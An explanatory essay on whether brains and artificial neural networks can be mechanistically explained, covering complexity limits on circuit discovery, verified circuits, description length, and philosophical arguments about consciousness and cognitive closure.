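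A less demanding question can be much easier to answer, as one of Ramaswamy's own examples shows. Suppose the neuroscientist wants any set of the worm's neurons that is sufficient for the behaviour, and one neuron that this set cannot do without. She lists the 302 neurons in any order and silences the first 151. If the behaviour survives, she silences more of the list, and if it fails, she silences fewer, halving the remaining range each time. After at most nine experiments, she has found a neuron whose silencing stops the behaviour when all the neurons before it are already silenced. That neuron and those after it form the sufficient set. Ramaswamy calculates that a brain with a hundred billion neurons would need only about 40 experiments. The set may, however, include a great many neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

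He also notes that most of the animals he considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. Testing each neuron once, even at one per second, would therefore take longer than the animal's lifetime. This practical limit does not depend on any conjecture, but researchers can ease it by testing many neurons at once or by combining results across individuals.

In 2020 theorists proved that finding minimal sufficient sets or vital neurons is PSPACE-hard, even given a full description of the circuit. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The proof shows that even simulating such circuits is PSPACE-hard. A circuit with feedback can pass through exponentially many states before it settles or repeats. Simulation is less of an obstacle for a behaviour that lasts a second or two,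 because it has to cover only a limited number of steps, but searching through the possible sets of neurons can still be hard.

In the 2021 paper *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?*, Patricia Rich and three colleagues modelled a cognitive scientist who observes behaviour and looks for a theory that could produce it. They proved that this task is intractable in general, and that some versions of it cannot be solved by any procedure. The scientist in their model has only behaviour to work from, whereas people who study artificial networks can also examine the networks' internal workings.

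### Hard and easy questions about artificial networks

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on a single input, even when every weight is known.

They did so by turning the guest problem into a network. A party with 5 guests and 6 pairs who know each other becomes a network of 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 units, with one unit for each guest, one for each pair, and two for input and output. This network contains a sufficient circuit of 8 units exactly when three guests all know one another. The circuit has one unit for each of the three guests, one for each of the three pairs they form, and the two for input and output. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit in any network would therefore also solve the guest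 problem for any party.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified the computational complexity of many questions that interpretability researchers ask. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of simple layers that also form part of every transformer. The table gives some of their results for questions about known inputs. The results labelled "hard" depend on the standard conjectures.

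| What researchers want to find | Exact answer | Guaranteed approximation |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that gives the same output on its own | Hard | Hard |
| The smallest set of units whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| The smallest set of units whose activity, copied from one input, produces that input's output on others | Hard | Hard |
| The smallest set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
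| Whether the output survives the removal of any few units from a chosen group | Hard, but feasible for small groups | Unknown in general |
| Units that respond strongly to one set of inputs but not to another | Feasible | Not needed |
| A sufficient circuit and one unit it cannot do without | Feasible | Not needed |

Approximation fails in several senses. For example, no fast method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or find the smallest one with high probability in every case. Making the network shallower does not remove the difficulty.

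Questions about every possible input can be harder still. A network with 100 on-or-off input units has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs, so checking even one proposed circuit on all of them may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass a set of tests often fail on unfamiliar inputs. For a single input, researchers can translate the search for a sufficient circuit into a standard logic problem. Existing software often solves such problems quickly, even though they are NP-complete (NP-hard and themselves in NP).

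Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the circuit to be the smallest possible or below a set size. A sufficient circuit is trivial to find, because the whole network is one, and the last row of the table shows that researchers can quickly find one with a known breaking point. A circuit somewhat larger than necessary may still explain how a network adds. The theorems rule out a fast automatic method that always finds the smallest sufficient circuit, but mechanistic explanation remains possible.

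### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast method must fail on some networks, but these may be contrived networks built to encode other hard problems. Training might produce networks with structure that makes circuits easy to find, and evolution might have done the same for brains. Explaining a particular trained network does not require a method that works on every possible network.

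Ramaswamy accepts that his analysis covers only the worst case, but argues that the circuits in his proofs look rather simple, so circuits that perform more complicated tasks should be at least as hard to understand. This is plausible but unproven, because a complicated circuit may have regularities that a simple one lacks. Nanda's team, for example, found such regularities in a network with hundreds of units.

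Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which current search methods disagree with one another or find circuits that do not behave like the full network. Those failures could also occur because the methods are poor or because many good circuits exist, so they do not show that trained networks are worst cases. Establishing a principled limit for real systems would require a proof that typical trained networks, or typical brains, are hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues recommend identifying whatever structure trained networks have and designing methods that exploit it.

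### Circuits with proven guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that some circuits match their networks over a whole range of inputs. They used verification software, which calculates what a network can output across the range instead of testing individual inputs. For instance, if a unit doubles its input, inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 must give outputs between 1.8 and 2.2. The software checked whether the scores of the full network and a proposed circuit could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in the range.

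The search began with the whole network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still held. The components were single neurons in the digit network and channels in the others. For comparison, the team ran the same search but tested each removal only on sample images. They then checked whether the resulting circuits would stay within the tolerance when the images changed slightly.

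| Task | Components in network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held up | Size of proven circuit | Time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Animals and vehicles | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

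The sampled circuits took less than a second each on average, but most of them failed after changes too small to have appeared in the tests. The proven circuits were only slightly larger on average, and none of them failed, as the proof guaranteed.

The guarantee covers only small changes to a few chosen images, and extending it can make the circuit less useful as an explanation. For the digit network, the guarantees for the circuits in the table hold when each pixel value changes by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, the average proven circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, making it not much simpler than the full network.

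The team also looked for the smallest possible circuits in the digit network, under a condition that also varied the activity of the neurons left out. They searched for small groups of neurons from which every valid circuit must include at least one. If two such groups have no neuron in common, every valid circuit needs at least two neurons. Many overlapping groups together give a lower bound on the circuit's size. In some runs, the circuit they had found matched this bound, which proved that no valid circuit could be smaller. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, but the team managed it for some inputs to a trained network of 31 neurons.

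Verification is NP-hard too. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds, and their checks of the sampled circuits were inconclusive in 1 to 5 per cent of cases. Current verification tools cannot handle the largest models. The digit network has 10,479 weights and biases, while large language models have billions. The team expects its method to work on larger networks as verification improves, but nobody yet knows how large a network it can handle before it requires too much computation.

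## The length of an explanation and what a person can follow

An explanation can be correct and still be too long for anyone to follow. When Hadad and colleagues widened the guarantee on their circuits, the average circuit grew to more than nine-tenths of the digit network. That matters little in a network of 31 neurons, but nine-tenths of a large language model would still be billions of weights.

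Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students on a course can learn what each line does. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels that they grasp how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They suggest that a good summary of the trained network would let a programmer write it directly as ordinary code, with no training, but in 2019 they had no such summary to offer.

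### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but Lillicrap and Kording give just three rules that let a player never lose. They estimate that Go has around 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonably likely games, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well. They argue that the rules of good Go have a heavy tail, meaning that however well a player chooses a small number of rules to learn, the remaining ones still matter a great deal.

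For example, suppose each new rule halves a player's mistakes. Seven rules then remove more than 99 per cent of them. Now suppose instead that ten rules remove half the mistakes, and each further halving multiplies the total number of rules needed by ten. A hundred rules then remove three-quarters of the mistakes, but removing more than 99 per cent takes ten million.

Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to resemble Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that uses such facts must store them. Lillicrap and Kording think good short models are possible for simpler tasks, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

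They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how a brain learns instead of what it has learned. A few equations can describe a network's layout, learning rule and measure of error, and something similar may be true of brains. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz puts the number of synapses in a human brain at around 100 trillion. The genome therefore has at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, which is too few to specify each synapse individually.

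An account of how networks learn helps someone who wants to build a different network, but it explains little about a particular trained one. Two people can run the same code, one on photographs of dogs and the other on X-rays, and get networks that do different things. To get either network from the code, a person also needs the training data, which are far longer than the code. As Lillicrap and Kording point out, someone could read out the contents of every image and its label, and the listener would still not understand the whole. A person would also have to examine the trained network, not just the code, to learn whether Elton's network found the lumbar vertebra by counting or by looking just above the kidneys.

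### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. It is an exact measure of how far a description of the string can be shortened. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

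Most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, as a simple count shows. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits. The number of programs that are at least 10 bits shorter is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−10</sup> = 2<sup>n−9</sup> − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 by 20 bits or more.

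The weights of a trained network, however, differ from a typical string because the training code, the data and the random starting values determine them, and the data have regularities of their own. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as this kind of compressibility. A table of a pendulum's positions may fill many pages, but a formula and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. A network that does well on new examples must have picked up some of the structure in its data.

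Low complexity does not guarantee a usable explanation. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned only by playing against itself. If the computers did their arithmetic in a fixed order, the training code, the rules of Go and one starting number for the random-number generator would be enough to reproduce its millions of weights. The network is therefore highly compressible in Kolmogorov's sense, even though Lillicrap and Kording use Go as their example of a task with no compact description. An even shorter program would play perfect Go by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish in practice. Neither program helps a person see why a move is good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

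Nobody can prove, in general, that a given network lacks a short description. Gregory Chaitin found the reason in the early 1970s:

1. Take any reliable system of axioms and write a program that works through all its proofs. The program looks for a proof that some string has no description shorter than a million bits, and prints the first such string it finds.
2. The search program is itself short, perhaps 10,000 bits.
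3. If it ever found such a proof, it would print the string. The string would then have a description of 10,000 bits, and the proof would be wrong.

A reliable proof system cannot prove that any particular string lacks a description shorter than some fixed length, even though nearly all sufficiently long strings lack one. The same holds for a file of weights. Producing a short description proves that one exists, but this method cannot prove that there is none.

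Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that people cannot meaningfully understand some trained networks. Because of Chaitin's theorem, such a proof would have to concern a narrower kind of description than all possible programs. Circuits are one such kind, and Hadad's team proved that, for some inputs, no valid circuit was smaller than the one they had found.

### Approximate descriptions

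Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest description that reproduces every digit of every weight, but an explanation can aim to reproduce only most of the network's answers. Engineers do something similar when they train a small network to imitate a large one. According to Lillicrap and Kording, engineers in 2019 could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading these numbers out at one per second would take about 28 hours, and the list would not explain how the network works.

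How much an explanation may leave out depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim, credited to Dmitry Vaintrob, that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that people must choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but a guarantee that the model will never do something dangerous requires much more detail. If the model's rules have a heavy tail, the guarantee might require nearly all of them.

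Some neuroscientists hope to summarise the brain as physicists summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure, but Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry the effects of experience since birth. This is a good reason to doubt that a few variables could summarise a whole brain. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could explain a single ability, since a few angles were enough to explain how Nanda's network adds.

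A task can also have a short description that the network does not use. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer, trained on simulated orbits, that learned to predict the movements of planets but did not discover the laws behind them. Describing the transformer's method may take more than the single page that Newton's laws need.

### Pugh's remark

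The physicist Emerson Pugh is credited with the remark that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by Pugh's son, who dated it to around 1938. The argument assumes that a more complicated brain can understand more but also has more to understand, so it can never understand itself.

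The remark gives no reason to think the two must grow together. A person who learns how one synapse gets stronger has learned something about trillions of others. No brain can keep a complete record of its own current state in one of its parts, because the part has fewer possible states than the whole. So people can't predict themselves exactly by simulating themselves in their own heads, but an explanation leaves out most of the detail.

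Like the argument from Gödel's theorem, Pugh's remark concerns a mind that studies itself alone. It applies to artificial networks only if they are too complicated for the people who study them to understand. Whether they are depends on how much of their complexity an adequate explanation has to include.

### Expert systems and language models

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models are valuable exactly where nobody can fully explain them. The argument runs:

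1. Suppose that someone has fully explained a language model.
2. The explanation is then a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Expert systems were a leading form of AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they knew as if-then rules, and had a computer apply the rules. These programs succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach.

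The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. In step 3, "expert system" means any set of readable rules, including rules nobody has found. The evidence for step 4 concerns only the systems that people built. Their failure suggests that specialists cannot state everything they know, but it does not show that no adequate rules exist. By the same reasoning, someone in 1900 could have concluded that no drawing could describe a working powered aeroplane, because nobody had yet drawn one that worked.

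Step 2 is easy to satisfy if taken literally. A model's program and weights are a very long list of instructions to multiply and add. A person can read each instruction, and together they give the right output for every input. If "human-readable" means that one person can take in the whole list, the argument is about length, and the history of expert systems does not show how short the best list could be.

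Nanda's network is a small counterexample to Cheng's conclusion. Its valuable ability was to add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, and the researchers explained that ability.

Cheng also appeals to skills that people cannot put into words. In an ancient Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox skillfully by adjusting everything at once. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has pushed. Cheng concludes that rules and language, which are discrete, cannot capture this continuous dependence even in principle.

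But physicists often describe continuous dependence. The path of each planet depends on the positions of all the others, and that dependence can be written in a single line of mathematics. Language models are also not truly continuous, since computers store their weights to a fixed number of digits. Cheng's further appeal to Gödel's theorem fails because the theorem does not stop a system from containing its own description.

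Cheng cites a recent theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. If a model's complexity means the length of its shortest exact description, the theorem is true by definition. An explanation that fails on a few inputs may still be good enough for its purpose, and Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific value and can make AI safer.

### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

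In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020) argues that neuroscientists now give up some understanding to get better predictions. Early models of visual neurons simply added up the light falling on the part of the visual field that excites the neuron. Anyone can tell without calculating that more light there will produce a stronger response, so these models meet Feynman's benchmark. However, they are bad at predicting responses to photographs and films of real scenes.

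Artificial networks make much better predictions. One team trained a network on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images, and it could then predict the cells' responses to new images. But the formula it learned is spread across its weights, so researchers can't tell just by looking at it how a change in the image would affect the cells' responses.

Chirimuuta concludes that models of this kind are either easy to understand or accurate, but not both. She doubts that better tools will remove the trade-off. Even if someone could write out the network's formula, it would have far more terms than the old models and none of their simple proportions. She limits the claim to complicated systems that scientists want to predict outside controlled conditions, since elsewhere in science a single model is often both accurate and easy to understand.

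Chirimuuta's more general view is that neuroscience always simplifies. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she writes that no model can represent a neural system in its full complexity, and that scientists simplify because they want knowledge they can use, for example in medicine. Neuroscientists also simplify the things they study. BJPS Review of Books' *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted* describes her point that they work with reduced preparations, removed from the body and from normal behaviour. The crab's ganglion in a dish is a good example. Simplifying in this way limits how complete an explanation can be, but it is also how most scientific explanations become short enough to use.

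Crook and Kästner accept that an accurate model may be harder to understand than a crude one. They answer that scientists want to understand the brain, not the model, and illustrate the difference with two imaginary researchers. Suppose that a response equals

0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.1e

Bob's model is a + b, and he understands it perfectly. Alice has the correct formula but always forgets the last term. When all five quantities are 10, the response is 27. Bob predicts 20 and Alice predicts 26. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she knows more about the response.

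The example works partly because Alice's formula is short. She can see that b matters most and that d hardly matters. Someone reading a formula with a million terms might find no part of it worth knowing by itself. Crook and Kästner acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether complicated models deepen understanding in practice.

One of their cases from real research is more persuasive. Researchers trained two kinds of network to hold items in memory, and gave one kind connections whose strength changed briefly with use. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with changeable connections coped better with the loss of connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This is evidence for a short claim about brains, that brief changes in synapses help to hold memories, and the researchers didn't need to explain the networks weight by weight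 to obtain it.

Chirimuuta's trade-off may hold for a single model but not for a whole field. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues note that neuroscientists usually combine partial models. To explain a neuron's electrical pulse, for example, they use separate models of the ion channels, the voltages and the chemical reactions that adjust the channels. The paper adds that what scientists find intelligible changes with training and time, and that later generations have built their work on ideas that baffled earlier ones.

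### Concepts that people may lack

A short explanation could still be beyond people if it relied on a concept they could not learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish these alien concepts from concepts that people lack now but could learn with effort and a good explanation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, or, in its weak form, most of it. Both forms allow people notes, tools and as much time as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they leave others to define which systems the principle covers.

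They compare their idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. But that fact is about imitation, while explanatory optimism requires that people can find and understand good summaries. Nobody has proved a comparable result about that ability.

Schwartz is much more pessimistic. He describes networks that identify unstable particles called top quarks from the debris of their decay. Physicists traditionally look in the debris for signs of another particle, the W boson, but networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but the network always outperforms those measurements alone. Schwartz thinks the network's power lies in this extra performance and that the unexplained part will grow. He suspects that machines may use concepts more powerful than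 symmetry, a central idea in modern physics, and that people may never understand those concepts.

The network's extra performance could come from concepts that no human could learn, or from thousands of small corrections that a physicist could understand one at a time, as in a game whose rules have a heavy tail. Better tools and more people would help with the corrections but not with the concepts. Nobody can tell which is present just from the fact that the network does better.

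Schwartz also responds to a proposal by Mario Krenn and colleagues that a machine which understands something should be able to teach it to a person. He writes that we do not expect to teach calculus to a cat, so we should not expect machines to explain everything to us. The comparison shows that minds can differ in what they can learn. But people, unlike cats, can write down intermediate results and ask what a symbol means, and they have learned many ideas this way that once seemed beyond them. It is unknown how much more they could learn by these means.

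### Understanding shared among people and machines

A group of people can follow an explanation that is too long for any one of them to follow alone. No engineer knows every part of an airliner in detail, but the engineers together can predict what will happen if one of them changes a valve. They can do this because the valve affects the rest of the aircraft in a limited number of known ways, so the engineer who changes it does not need to know how the radio works. If every part strongly affected every other, dividing the work among more engineers would help much less.

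Whether many people could share an explanation of a network therefore depends on whether the network separates into parts with simple connections between them. Lillicrap and Kording mention that brains may be strongly modular in this way, which could make them easier to understand than artificial networks. They also suggest that future AI systems might understand networks that people cannot.

If the only explanation came from an AI system and nobody could check it, people would have to trust it as they would an oracle. Cheng objects that a larger system could not solve the problem, because somebody would then have to explain that system. But it is not always necessary to explain the system in order to check its result. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Other mathematicians could confirm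 the result with their own programs, without knowing how Appel and Haken's computer worked.

People could test a machine's explanation of a network in a similar way. If the explanation predicts that removing certain units will make the network fail on certain sums, they can remove those units and check. A series of correct predictions would be evidence for the explanation even if no person could follow all of it. But the tests have to be good, and the AI agents that Khan's team studied were weak at testing.

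## Conscious experience and the claim that some questions are closed to us

Suppose somebody had a mechanistic explanation of the whole brain that was short enough to follow and correctly predicted the effect of every intervention. Many philosophers think it would still not explain why being in pain feels like anything. Some of them also think nobody will ever find out why it does.

### Du Bois-Reymond and Hilbert

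In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* (1872), the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond claimed to prove that science could never explain consciousness. He began by granting science far more knowledge than it is ever likely to have. Following the mathematician Laplace, he imagined a mind that knew the position of every atom and the forces acting on it, and could calculate the whole past and future. He called this "astronomical knowledge" because astronomers calculate the paths of planets in the same way.

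He thought astronomical knowledge of a muscle or a gland would explain everything about it except what matter and force ultimately are, which he also considered unknowable. Astronomical knowledge of a brain would explain reflexes, breathing and growth. It would show which atoms move when a person enjoys music, and people could watch the brain work out a sum as if it were a calculating machine. But they would see only matter in motion. He thought this knowledge would fully explain a brain in dreamless sleep, but not one having even the faintest dream.

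Du Bois-Reymond argued that all the energy of a movement in the brain goes into further movements or is stored, so none is left over to produce a feeling. He concluded that feelings lack a sufficient physical cause and are as unintelligible as a perpetual-motion machine. He also could not conceive how atoms of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen could care where they lie or how they move.

Du Bois-Reymond did not think that minds could exist without brains. He thought that if someone reassembled Julius Caesar's atoms as they were when Caesar stood at the Rubicon, the copy would have Caesar's ambitions and memories, but even the being who had assembled it would not understand why. Scientists can say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", about ordinary gaps in their knowledge, but he thought they must say *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about consciousness and the nature of matter.

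The argument from energy is weaker than he believed. It counts against the view that a feeling is something separate that the brain uses energy to produce, but not against the view that a feeling is itself a brain process. The heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules, so the motion needs no extra energy to produce the heat. Later philosophers have argued about whether pain could be a brain process in the same way.

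The mathematician David Hilbert gave the most famous reply to du Bois-Reymond's lecture. He spoke on 8 September 1930 to the same scientific society that had heard the lecture, and according to Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, he probably chose that audience for this reason. Soon afterwards he read the ending of his speech on the radio. Hilbert declared, "We must know, We will know," and said that mathematics had no *ignorabimus* and that, in his opinion, natural science had none either.

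The day before, at another meeting in the same city, Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem, which ruled out Hilbert's plan for the foundations of mathematics but had no bearing on consciousness. Hilbert had stated his view more carefully in 1900, when he said he expected every definite mathematical problem to be either answered or proved unsolvable under the given assumptions. Du Bois-Reymond argued from what he could not conceive, which is much weaker than a proof of impossibility.

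### Bats, pain and the hard problem

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to say what a physical explanation of experience would leave out. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. A person could learn everything about how the bat's ears and brain do this and still not know what it is like for the bat. Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows:

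1. An animal has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that animal.
2. What it is like depends on the animal's own point of view.
3. Science makes progress by describing things in ways that depend less on any particular point of view. A creature without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge.
4. A description of experience that left out the point of view would leave out the thing to be explained.

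Nagel thought that nobody yet understood how experience could be physical, but he did not conclude that it is non-physical. He hoped that people might develop new concepts for describing experience.

Joseph Levine gave the problem its usual name, the explanatory gap, in 1983. He compared two statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Once people know how moving molecules melt ice and expand metal, they have no further question about why this motion is heat. The firing of nerve fibres may explain why a person with a burnt hand pulls it away and cries out, but it seems to leave open why the firing hurts, or why it feels like pain rather than an itch. Levine presented this as a gap in what people can explain, so pain might still be nothing more than the firing of the fibres.

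In 1995 David Chalmers separated the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" one. The easy problems include explaining how a brain tells stimuli apart, combines information, directs attention, controls behaviour and reports its own states. He called them easy only by comparison, and expected the details to take a century or two to work out. Each concerns how the brain performs a function, so describing a mechanism that performs it would solve the problem. The hard problem is explaining why performing these functions comes with any experience. Chalmers argued that this question would remain even after scientists had explained every function, so no mechanism alone could answer it.

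The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that the question would remain once science had explained the brain's functions. He compared the hard problem to an old puzzle about life. Some biologists once thought that no mechanism could account for living things, but their successors explained growth, metabolism and reproduction one by one, and biologists no longer ask what else makes an organism alive. Chalmers answered that the cases differ because people who believed in a special life force doubted that a mechanism could perform the functions of life, whereas the hard problem arises even for someone who is sure that a mechanism can perform the functions of the brain.

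### McGinn's argument for closure

Nagel, Levine and Chalmers described a difficulty without claiming that it was permanent. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), did claim this, and tried to show that human minds are the cause. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. His argument can be set out in five steps:

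1. Some property of the brain, P, explains consciousness in an entirely natural way.
2. People could form a concept of P only through introspection or by perceiving the brain and reasoning from what they perceive.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. Perception, with or without instruments, reveals things arranged in space. Reasoning from such things leads only to more things of the same sort, such as molecules too small to see.
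5. People therefore cannot form a concept of P.

On this view, consciousness seems mysterious because of a shortcoming in us, not because it is a miracle, and another species might find P obvious. McGinn later called the bond between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery, a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel", as quoted in Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*.

The idea that minds have such limits owes much to the linguist Noam Chomsky. As McGinn notes, Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He compared people to rats, which can learn many mazes but could never learn one that required them to turn at every prime number. He also thought that a mind needs built-in structure to learn a language from a few years of scattered examples, and that the structure that makes some things easy to learn will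 put others out of reach.

It is hard to deny that human minds have some limits, but this doesn't show what those limits are. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, warns that people are often too quick to conclude from biology's constraints on science that parts of the world are closed to us. A constraint can affect how people think about a subject without putting any of it beyond them. For example, people probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but this has not put any number out of reach.

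Step 4 is the weakest part of McGinn's argument. Physicists started from what they could perceive and arrived at curved space-time and quantum states, which are unlike anything anyone perceives. Researchers can also combine the two sources that McGinn treats separately, by asking people what they experience while recording from their brains. McGinn could reply that this yields only a list of which brain states go with which experiences. That may be so, but chemists had long lists of which substances combine before anyone knew about electrons, and those lists helped them find the explanation.

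### Whether tools and better concepts would help

Dennett also argued that people can probably understand how brains produce experience, because they understand the question. A monkey cannot understand the theory of electrons, but it cannot wonder about electrons either. Mathematics offers a partial counterexample. Anyone can understand the question of whether a certain long string has a short description, yet by Chaitin's theorem a given proof system may be unable to prove the answer. People still understand both possible answers in that case, whereas McGinn's claim requires an answer that people could not understand at all. McGinn can reply that the question uses only familiar concepts, "brain" and "experience", while the answer needs one that nobody has. Dennett's argument therefore makes closure less likely without ruling it out.

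People who hold McGinn's kind of view are often called mysterians. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that mysterians consider only the unaided brain. In an article in The Conversation, Boudry gives the example of X-rays and ultrasound, which nobody can sense but instruments can detect. Writing, mathematics, computers and collaboration extend reasoning as instruments extend the senses, and people can combine these aids in an unlimited number of ways. Boudry and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on mysterians to show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination would bring anyone closer to a solution.

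They also think that writers on the subject confuse two kinds of limitation. *The end of inquiry?*, an earlier version of their paper, distinguishes being able to represent something from having an intuitive understanding of it. Nobody can picture a cube in four dimensions. Yet it is easy to work out that it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners, and that if each edge is 1 centimetre long, the distance between opposite corners is

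√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 centimetres

A theory of consciousness could correctly predict which brain states go with which experiences, including ones nobody had yet studied, and still leave its readers feeling that the link makes no sense.

Mysterians can answer that the tools supply data and calculations but not the missing concept. A brain scanner produces another picture of things in space, which will not help according to step 4, and a group of rats would do no better at the prime-number maze than a single rat. Mysterians can also reject the burden of proof, since nobody could examine every possible combination of tools. Neither side has met that burden, because Boudry and colleagues have not shown that any combination would work, and McGinn's argument covers every combination only if step 4 is true.

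Another reply is that the gap lies in human concepts, not in nature. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. If he had also forgotten his name, he could have had a complete plan of the shop, with everyone marked on it by name, and still not known which of them he was. The plan would have included every fact about the shop, but he would have had no way to connect it with himself. Brian Loar and other philosophers think something similar is true of pain. People think about pain in one way when they feel or remember it and in another when they study nerve fibres. Because neither concept can be derived from the other, the two seem to refer to different things even if they refer to the same thing.

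McGinn considered a version of this reply and rejected it because he thought people really lack the concept of P. Chalmers offered a dilemma. If science can fully explain the special way in which people think about pain, then a creature with all the same mechanisms and no feelings would think that way too, so this way of thinking cannot account for what people know when they know how pain feels. If science cannot explain it, a new explanatory gap has replaced the old one. Defenders of Loar's view answer that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove, namely that people know something about pain that such a creature would not. If they are right, people may always feel that the scientific explanation leaves something out, but no fact about brains would be beyond science.

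### The stars and the perpetual-motion machine

Both sides appeal to history. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could determine the distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never study their chemical composition. In 1859 and 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to determine it. Each element, when heated as a gas, gives off light of particular colours, and it absorbs the same colours from light that passes through it. Sunlight spread out by a prism has a pair of dark lines at exactly the yellow that glowing sodium gives off, so the Sun's outer layers contain sodium. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these dark lines by 1815, and his results had been in print for about twenty years when Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew that the lines revealed chemical composition.

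Hilbert used this example in his Königsberg speech, where, according to University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert*, he said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because none exists. One mistaken example does not prove that every problem can be solved, and other claims of impossibility have held up. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Inventors have kept proposing them since, and none has worked.

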